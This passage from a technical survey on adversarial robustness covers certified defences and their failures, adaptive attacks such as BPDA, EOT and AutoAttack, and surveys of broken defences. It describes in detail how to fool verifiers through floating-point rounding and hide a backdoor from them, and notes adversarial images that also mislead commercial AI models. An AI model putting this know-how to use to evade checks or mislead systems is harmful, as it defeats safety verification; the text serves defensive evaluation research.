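The same bias affects realistic classifiers, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. On CIFAR-10, training methods with a high ACR did better than plain noise training on easy images but worse on hard ones, and had lower clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues then modified plain noise training to discard hard images and concentrate on easy ones, and obtained the highest ACR yet reported on CIFAR-10.

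The individual certificates are still valid. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it doesn't show where on that curve a method gains or loses. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set instead. Readers can use it to calculate certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of samples.

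## Checking what a certificate covers

A valid certificate is little help if the prediction is wrong, if the attacker has already moved the input further than the certified radius, or if the attacker makes a kind of change that the norm measures badly. Rounding errors and programming mistakes can also make a certificate invalid.

### Stable predictions and correct ones

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which researchers can identify because test images are labelled. A deployed system has no labels, so it can report only that its prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the prediction is made, and that no current method comes close to this.

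Users of such a system need to know how often a certified answer is right, which certified accuracy doesn't measure. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, for example, has 41.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. It misclassifies the other 59.0% of images, and these figures don't show how many of those wrong answers are also certified. If all of them were, only 28% of the certified answers would be right. The true share is probably much higher, because wrong answers tend to have smaller gaps between the top two scores. Papers could also report the share of test images with a certified wrong answer, which would let readers calculate the true share.

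### Certificates for altered images

A deployed system has only the image it receives. If an attacker has changed that image by more than the original's certified radius, the original's certificate no longer applies, and the system computes a new one around the altered image. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed an attack in *Breaking certified defenses* that makes the system give a wrong answer with a strong certificate.

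Their Shadow Attack removes PGD's limit on the norm and maximises

S(x + δ) − λ₁ · C(δ) − λ₂ · TV(δ) − λ₃ · D(δ)

S is high when the model gives a chosen wrong class a strong certificate. The other terms make the perturbation hard to notice. C penalises the average change in each colour channel, TV penalises differences between the perturbation's neighbouring pixels, and D penalises unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can have a large norm and still look natural.

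Against randomised smoothing, S rewards agreement on the wrong class among 400 noisy copies of the image, because the certified radius depends on how noisy copies are classified. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. On images where the classifier did not abstain, the attack always succeeded when it could change the colour channels separately, and 98.5% of the time when it had to change them equally. The table compares the average certified radii.

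| Dataset | σ | Unmodified images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii at every noise level, so a large radius did not indicate that an image was genuine. The attack was less effective on ImageNet at the higher noise levels, perhaps partly because it tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation.

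They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, using the interval-based training loss to find images with certifiable wrong answers. At a budget of 2/255, an average of 46% of the attack images received a certificate for the wrong class from the smaller networks and 50% from the larger ones. The same networks certified the right class for only 42% and 46% of unmodified images. At 8/255 the attack succeeded on about 33% of images, while the networks certified the right class for 28% to 29% of unmodified ones. (The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which does not match its own table.)

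The certificates are still correct, because no image within the radius has a different prediction and the original image lies outside that radius. Ghiasi and colleagues claim that the changes look natural, but they support this with sample pictures rather than a test on people, so it is hard to say how many of the images people would notice had been changed.

Attackers can also use certificates to find smaller perturbations. If the original image has a certified radius r, they can skip every perturbation shorter than r. Once they have found an adversarial example, they can use its certificate to work out how far they can move it back towards the original while the model still misclassifies it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) introduces an attack that exploits certificates. It reports that the attack produces the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces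 the median perturbation size by more than 10%. Showing users certified radii therefore gives attackers useful information.

### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Even for a linear classifier, whose exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the computed radius can come out slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in the resulting gap:

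1. Find the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. For a ReLU network, this takes repeated linear approximations.
2. Move the input in that direction by the computed radius.
3. Try many neighbouring floating-point values and keep any that changes the prediction without exceeding the computed radius.

Ordinary attacks such as PGD miss these examples because their steps are far too coarse. When Jin and colleagues measured the perturbation's length in standard floating-point arithmetic, their search found such examples for more than 50% of inputs on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for MNIST and up to 15% on a neural network. That measurement can round the length down, so they also used a guaranteed upper bound on it. The success rates were then lower but still above zero, so some of the certificates were false.

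Many of the errors are tiny, some as small as 10⁻¹³, and an attacker limited to ordinary 8-bit images can't make changes that small. But errors grow with the number of inputs and operations, and the largest that Jin and colleagues exploited was about 1,000. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is therefore not reliable. They could still break some certificates after reducing the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up at every step.

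Randomised smoothing has a subtler problem with floating-point rounding. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2023), Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier for which standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, although there was an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. When a computer adds noise to an input, the last digits of the rounded sum can reveal the original input. A base model can use those digits to change its vote abruptly between two nearby inputs, which the proof rules out for true Gaussian noise. Their repair uses noise on a fixed grid of values, so the sums are exact. It takes about as long as ordinary smoothing and gave matching certificates for the standard classifiers they tested, so the flaw doesn't seem to affect ordinary networks.

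### Networks built to deceive a verifier

A complete verifier can also make rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents inputs that such a verifier wrongly declares robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) instead considered an attacker who designs a network and submits it for certification.

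Their network has one input between 0 and 1. For part of that range, one unit should compute ω − ω + 1 = 1, which puts the input in the first class. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the correct result. But double-precision numbers have only 53 significant bits, so if ω is very large and a solver computes ω + 1 − ω, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Every input between 0 and 1 then appears to belong to the second class.

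Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on such networks with three different solvers. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings, with ω between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁷⁰. An adversarial example existed in every case, but every solver reported none. Because a weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, they also replaced it with a product of much smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. All three solvers still missed the adversarial examples whenever ω was above 2⁵⁴, and in more than 92% of cases at 2⁵⁴.

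The same trick can hide a backdoor, a trigger that makes a network misbehave. For the trigger, Zombori and colleagues used the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image. The verifier missed the backdoor completely. A very small change to the weights defeats this construction, but Zombori and colleagues suspect that others are possible.

Interval arithmetic does not fully solve the problem, because the result of a sum also depends on the order of the additions. The car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) gives the example of adding 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in slides on a verification project. In double precision, (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2, but (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³. A verifier that uses the first order computes an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2, and a deployed network that uses the second produces a value outside it. Ordinary processors and graphics processors may add the same numbers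 in different orders. Continental announces two verifiers designed to cover every order, but both were still unpublished in February 2026.

### Mistakes in verifiers and certifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and bugs as well as rounding can make their answers wrong. When one tool claims a proof and no other tool can find either a proof or a counterexample, nobody can tell whether the claim is true. This is the case for ACT's extra proofs for the vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem by testing verifiers on networks trained to have known counterexamples that common attacks fail to find. A verifier that claims to have proved a property with a known counterexample must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers this way, but a perfect score would not prove that a verifier has none.

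Lipschitz certificates need much simpler programs, but these can fail too. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that attackers could exploit earlier implementations. Brau and colleagues cite one demonstration in which the reference code for GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples lay within that distance. One weakness is that the power method can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. An alternative, Gram iteration, approaches the constant from above, so stopping it early only makes the certified radii smaller.

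Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour. This gives assurance that the program implements the certificate correctly, but someone still has to check that the deployed network performs the same computation.

### Changes that the norm does not cover

A norm budget can exclude changes that people barely notice. Raising every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 brightens it very slightly, but this change has a Euclidean length of 0.43, more than the largest radius usually reported for Lipschitz networks on that dataset (108/255, or 0.42). Changing a 5 by 5 pixel patch from black to white affects only 2.4% of the image but has a length of 8.7. A certificate at the reported radius gives no guarantee against either change, though the model may still classify the changed images correctly.

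Experiments suggest that robustness to one type of perturbation often fails to carry over to others. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against l-infinity perturbations, was highly vulnerable to l2 perturbations and to large changes in a few pixels. The network's reliance on thresholds may help explain this, since a large change to a single pixel easily pushes its value across a threshold.

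Rotations and small shifts can change many pixel values by large amounts while leaving the object intact, so a norm is a poor measure of how much they alter the image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues showed in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017) that these movements alone fool ordinary image classifiers on a significant fraction of inputs, and that training against l-infinity perturbations gives little protection. Someone who expects rotations or patches needs a defence and a certificate designed for them.

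### Whether norm-ball robustness is worth certifying

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the usual threat model, in which an attacker must start from a given input and may change it only imperceptibly. They looked for real security problems that fit this model and found no convincing case in the papers on such defences. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another image. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Attackers can also look for unmodified inputs that the model already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to start from what real attackers can do.

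Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend research on certified robustness in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They argue that models in security-critical uses must at least be robust to small perturbations, since a model that fails under tiny changes can hardly be safe under larger ones. They also argue that certification ends the cycle in which each new attack breaks the latest defence, and that local robustness may have benefits unrelated to attacks. Two of them, Kai Hu and Matt Fredrikson, later developed LipNeXt, so they have a stake in whether certification is considered worthwhile.

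The two positions are largely compatible, because a minimum requirement need not describe a realistic attacker. The harder issue is how much accuracy is lost in meeting the requirement. Mangal and colleagues doubt that accuracy and certified robustness must conflict, but current certified ImageNet networks still lose a great deal of clean accuracy. If a certified network misclassifies 59% of unmodified photographs, an attacker has plenty of inputs that need no perturbation. The objection of Gilmer and colleagues is still strong on such a task, but it is weaker where a certified network is nearly as accurate as an ordinary one.

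### Reading one published result

The largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy and 68.6% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 72/255. If the certificates are valid, no attack within that radius can change the model's correct predictions on that 68.6% of test images. The guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling, so it has no statistical error rate.

The network misclassifies 7.3% of test images. Even if it certified all of those wrong answers, at least 90% of its certified predictions on unmodified test images would be right. An attacker who can make larger changes may still get a certificate for a wrong answer, and Hu and colleagues did not test LipNeXt against the Shadow Attack.

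It is less clear how rounding affects the certificates. Hu and colleagues trained the network in a 16-bit format, and their certificates assume a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. If rounding allowed each of the network's 32 blocks to stretch a perturbation by an extra 0.1%, the constant would be about 1.03 and the certified radii about 3% too large. That would invalidate only the certificates close to the limit, but they give no bound on the error. Programming mistakes are less likely than in a large verifier, because the method avoids the power method and computes its certificate from the network's scores with only a subtraction and a division.

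The certified radius corresponds to an l-infinity budget of only about 1.3/255, so in an ordinary 8-bit image it covers changing every colour value by one level but not by two. It does not cover rotations, patches or most visible changes.

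## Testing a defence with an attack made for it

Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them is that attacks have failed. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence paper to a claimed proof that no attack can succeed. They argue that readers should presume a defence isn't robust until its evaluation convinces them. On this view, a serious flaw in the evaluation is enough reason to doubt the defence, even if nobody has broken it yet.

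For an image classifier, a careful evaluation takes six steps:

1. Write down the claim and the threat model.
2. Run AutoAttack as a minimum.
3. Look for any part of the defence that impedes the search.
4. Adapt the attack to that part, and check that the adapted attack works.
5. For each input, keep the result of the most damaging attack.
6. Publish the code and the weights.

### A claim that others can test

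Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031, when the attacker has full white-box access. In their view, a convincing threat model at least lets the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

Keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on public image models, and the resulting images also misled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

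A threat model shouldn't cap the attacker's computation at a few thousand steps. A defence doesn't make a model more robust if it only increases the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because PGD often gave misleading results. They traced many of PGD's failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

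APGD, a variant of projected gradient descent (PGD), starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found so far. The search therefore ranges across the allowed region at first and later concentrates on one part of it.

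Cross-entropy causes trouble when a model is very confident. If the probability of the correct class is almost 1, the gradient is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. A model can get into this state simply by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

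where z_y is the score of the correct class. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two classes score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong.

AutoAttack consists of:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image.
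- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface, and it also tries nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The attacks differ so much because each fails badly on some models. For one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy under APGD was 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss discontinuous. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

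For models that use randomness, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step of APGD. They leave out FAB because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness undoes the change in the predicted class. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Warning signs

Certain patterns in the results of standard attacks suggest that gradients are misleading the search. Athalye and colleagues list the first five below.

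- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks. Many small steps should find perturbations at least as damaging as one large step does. If they don't, the search has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a worse result means that the extra information, usually the gradient, did harm.
- An unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so an adversarial example certainly exists.
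- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Blind guessing should not outperform a directed search.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. Adversarial examples within the smaller budget are still available, and the attacker has many further options.
- More steps keep helping. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the reported figure depends on when it stopped.

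The last sign shows that the attack stopped searching too early, whether or not the defence masks gradients. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence originally evaluated with ten steps of PGD. In the paper's tests, the defence kept 48% accuracy after ten steps and 0% after 100.

A defence can mask gradients without showing these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise papers that treat the absence of the first five signs as proof of robustness. Their example is defences that inject random noise into the network, where the signs don't catch every case of gradient masking.

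### Three causes and their remedies

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how a defence is built. They identify three causes, and each needs a different attack.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or because the calculation is numerically unstable. Rounding and JPEG compression are typical examples. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards to get its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient backwards. If a preprocessing step g hardly changes the image, the substitute can be the identity function:

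gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

Other steps need a closer approximation. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp when computing gradients. In its original evaluation, the defence had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more iterations.

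Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss over the random transformations t, using the fact that

gradient of E[ L(t(x)) ] = E[ gradient of L(t(x)) ]

In practice the attacker averages the gradient over several independent draws. Averaging 20 draws reduces the random error to less than a quarter of the error from a single draw.

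"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed one such defence, which randomly resizes and pads ImageNet images. The paper reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small fixed set of random patterns, and dismissed an attack on the whole range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

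Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop before classifying, for example an optimisation that cleans the image. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger. Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the loop leaves h(z) unchanged, and then searches over z.

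Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with a close match from an image generator, shows a limit of this method. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence altered them because its search for a match is imperfect, so the attack failed. The researchers then switched to BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images.

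### Rounding the inputs of the linear classifier

The linear classifier from the opening section shows how masking can mislead an evaluation. It has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and offset −0.9, and it gives the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) a margin of 0.3. Suppose a defender rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1 before classification, hoping to erase small perturbations.

As in Goodfellow's staircase example, rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. PGD started at the clean input never moves, so the margin it finds is 0.3 at every budget. The evaluator would conclude that the prediction is robust at ε = 0.1.

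With BPDA, the attacker treats rounding as the identity when computing the gradient. This gives the gradient of the original classifier, and at ε = 0.1 the attack finds the same adversarial example as before, (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). Rounding leaves this point unchanged, so the label changes.

| Budget ε | True worst margin without rounding | True worst margin with rounding | Margin PGD reports with rounding |
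|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.30 |

Rounding erases every perturbation below 0.05, but it enlarges each change just above that size to 0.1. The smallest successful perturbation therefore falls from about 0.086 to just over 0.05. At ε = 0.08, the defence makes a robust prediction vulnerable, even though testing with PGD shows an improvement.

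With the same budget, the attack moves the input to (0.52, 0.28, 0.32), which rounds to (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) and flips the label. The attacker sees the flip because BPDA keeps the rounding on the forward pass. An attacker who dropped the rounding on both passes would calculate a margin of 0.02 and think the attack had failed.

The example also shows one of the warning signs, which is that random sampling can succeed where gradient steps fail. At ε = 0.1, about one random point in 21 flips the label, so PGD with 100 random starts would almost certainly succeed, even though its gradient steps contribute nothing. Random starts would rarely help with an image, which has thousands of values instead of three.

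### Matching the attack's loss to the decision rule

As the BETA example showed, a higher loss doesn't always mean an error, even on an ordinary classifier. The mismatch between loss and error can be worse when the system also has a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs.

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool both the detector and the classifier. Pintor and colleagues tested a network that treats rejection as an extra class. An attack that only lowers the score of the correct class can push the image into the rejection class, which means the attack has failed. When they made the attack avoid that class and gave it more steps, accuracy fell from 75% to 3%.

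Zimmermann and colleagues found that the original evaluation of another detector, by Yang and colleagues, had used an attack that was not designed to evade the detector. They gave the attack a second objective, which pulls the image's internal features towards those of a genuine image that the detector accepts. The defence's accuracy fell from a reported 99% to below 12%.

Even the choice of label can affect the result. In the evaluation of a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack used the model's predicted label instead of the true one. On images the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake and so raised the measured accuracy.

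Defences for online services can distort the loss on purpose. The defence AAA changes the scores that a service returns but never the top class. In one version, the reported loss repeatedly rises and falls as the true loss falls, so an attack that accepts only improvements gets stuck. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) bypassed this defence by alternating between lowering and raising the reported loss, changing direction whenever progress stopped. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

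Their replacement breaks up the reported loss so that neither direction is reliable, but so far the evidence for its robustness comes from their own analysis and tests. Both defences leave every predicted label unchanged, so they can't affect the model's robust accuracy. They can only make adversarial examples harder to find for an attacker who relies on the scores.

### Checking the attack's search

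Pintor and colleagues turned common failures of gradient attacks into automatic checks:

| Failure | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within an l2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws, as in EOT |
| Wrong point returned | The final point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best point |
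| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack on a stand-in model | The example fools the stand-in but not the defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Search stuck in a bad region | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | Change the loss |

The third failure is a plain programming error, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

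The checks were applied to seven defences whose evaluations had known flaws. Repairing the attacks accordingly reduced accuracy to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All and to at most 3% for the others. An adversarially trained network triggered none of the checks and kept 48% accuracy. Each model was tested on only 100 images, so the figures are approximate.

The unlimited-budget check is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues tested six further models, most of them from RobustBench. All six triggered the check, and the team called those evaluations unreliable. A failed unlimited attack proves that the search can get stuck, but it doesn't show how many adversarial examples the search missed within the normal budget.

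### Planting a known adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a problem where the right answer is known. They modify the defended network so that every test image certainly has an adversarial example, and see whether the attack finds it. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed region and others on its edge.
2. Pass them all through the defended network, without its last layer.
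3. Train a new last layer that gives the clean image and the inner points one label and the edge points the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class network, where every edge point is an adversarial example.
5. Run a random search with about as many queries, to see how hard the problem is.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images and clearly beats the random search. The evaluator starts with the hardest version of the test and makes it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If it never does, the attack fails.

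Eleven of 13 published evaluations failed the test, and all 13 had overestimated robustness. One of the 11 evaluated a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. Its attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. The code had left the batch normalisation layers in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After this was corrected and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test with a perfect score, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

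Detectors need a second, inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector flags. An attack that does not account for the detector may pass one of the two tests by luck but should fail the other.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used the attack on predicted labels, which works correctly on the test because the new network classifies every clean image correctly. The test was too easy for the other defence, because random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Passing is therefore necessary but doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, so failing doesn't mean that an attack is useless. Even stronger attacks were probably possible in those four cases.

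### What AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack relies on the model having usable gradients and a fixed rule that always returns a class. Pintor and colleagues ran its two APGD attacks alone on defences that don't meet these conditions. One defence compressed images as JPEGs and distorted the output scores. APGD couldn't compute gradients through it, so the researchers attacked the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. The defended model kept 51% accuracy when APGD used the cross-entropy loss and 70% when it used the DLR loss, but 1% under an attack adapted to the defence. A detector-based defence kept 68% accuracy against APGD with the DLR loss because the model rejected the adversarial examples.

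The complete AutoAttack would probably do better than APGD alone, because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. But AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% robust accuracy, roughly twice the 9% that Pintor and colleagues reached by averaging the gradient over 2,000 random points.

AutoAttack also stops after a fixed number of steps, and it works only with the usual norms. Liang and colleagues address both limits with a general-purpose solver. The solver accepts almost any distance measure that is differentiable nearly everywhere, and reports how close each solution is to meeting the conditions for a local optimum. An evaluator can then continue the search for images on which it stopped too early.

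Some of the adapting can be automated. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose and combine attacks, drawing on AutoAttack's components. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues conclude that truly adaptive attacks can't be automated. They defeated 13 defences whose authors had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have been enough for all of them. A program can search through known attacks and settings, but a person still has to understand an unfamiliar component well enough to design a substitute for it.

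### Reporting the result

Evaluators should combine attacks input by input, counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another breaks images 3 to 6. Each leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 40%. For one CIFAR-10 defence in the tests of Croce and Hein, the best single attack left 29.10% accuracy and all four together left 26.93%. With a randomised model, picking the worst of many runs would also count errors caused by chance, so Croce and Hein choose the attack that does best on average for each input.

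Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes in 2019, but they describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Researchers can easily treat such a checklist as a formality. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) responds to every item and includes an attack designed for its own model, but it also labels the standard Carlini–Wagner attack as adaptive.

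Publishing the code and trained weights makes a claim easier to test, because others can then attack the same model. Athalye and colleagues also ask for every setting of the defence. The error in Sarkar and colleagues' evaluation was in the code, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that such flaws are hard to spot from a paper alone.

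## Which published defences survived adaptive attacks

Most of the evidence comes from three surveys, each testing a group of published defences against attacks designed for them. Studies of single defences add detail about how defences fail.

| Survey | How it chose the defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors, from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples | Five added no robustness, three added a little, two helped only on simple datasets |
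| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | All nine defences at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | Six fell completely, one partly, two kept their claims |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen defences from three conferences, one for each idea | All thirteen fell well below their claims |

### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten defences that try to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Six worked much less well than their papers had reported, even when the attacker ignored the detector. All ten failed to some degree when the attacker took the detector into account.

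To detect adversarial examples, Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for them, while Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell them from genuine images. On MNIST, both detectors caught about 98% of adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know about the detector, but an attacker who did know evaded them every time.

This survey measured how much an attack had to change an image to succeed, so it has no accuracies to compare. Without a detector, the average successful perturbation had a Euclidean length of 2.05. It rose to 2.26 with the first detector and 2.31 with the second, a very small gain. On CIFAR-10, for which neither paper had claimed robustness, catching 70% of the attacks also meant rejecting 40% of genuine images.

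Evading the separate detector took some care, because the attack had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra class, whose score was

(d + 1) · (highest class score)

where d is the detector's output, positive for a suspicious image. If the highest class score is 10, then d = 0.2 gives the extra class a score of 12, so it wins, and d = −0.2 gives it 8, so it loses. An ordinary attack on the merged classifier therefore has to satisfy both networks. The formula also keeps all the scores on a similar scale, which gradient attacks need. More obvious loss functions often made the detectors look much stronger than they were.

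### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), excluding two with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | After the new attack |
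|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | no comparable figure | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | no comparable figure | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | no comparable figure | 55% |
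| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The budget was 0.031 in the l-infinity norm for most rows and 0.015 for cascade adversarial training, while input transformations and Defense-GAN had an l2 budget. Defense-GAN is the one defence that the attacks broke only partly. Including local intrinsic dimensionality, which compares an image's distances to its neighbours, is slightly unfair because its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence, although their paper did argue that it was hard to evade.

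Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's units. Its paper tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step, but averaging the gradient over ten random draws defeated it. PixelDefend cleans each input with an image generator before classification. Its paper dismissed an attack on the whole system because differentiating through the cleaning loop was too difficult, but BPDA doesn't need that derivative.

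Some of these papers also combined their defence with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined this way had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The combined network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, so it did not learn to resist a stronger one. Results in the original paper already gave reason to doubt the claimed accuracy, because adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than the paper's own white-box attack caused. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training did not improve robustness either.

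### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

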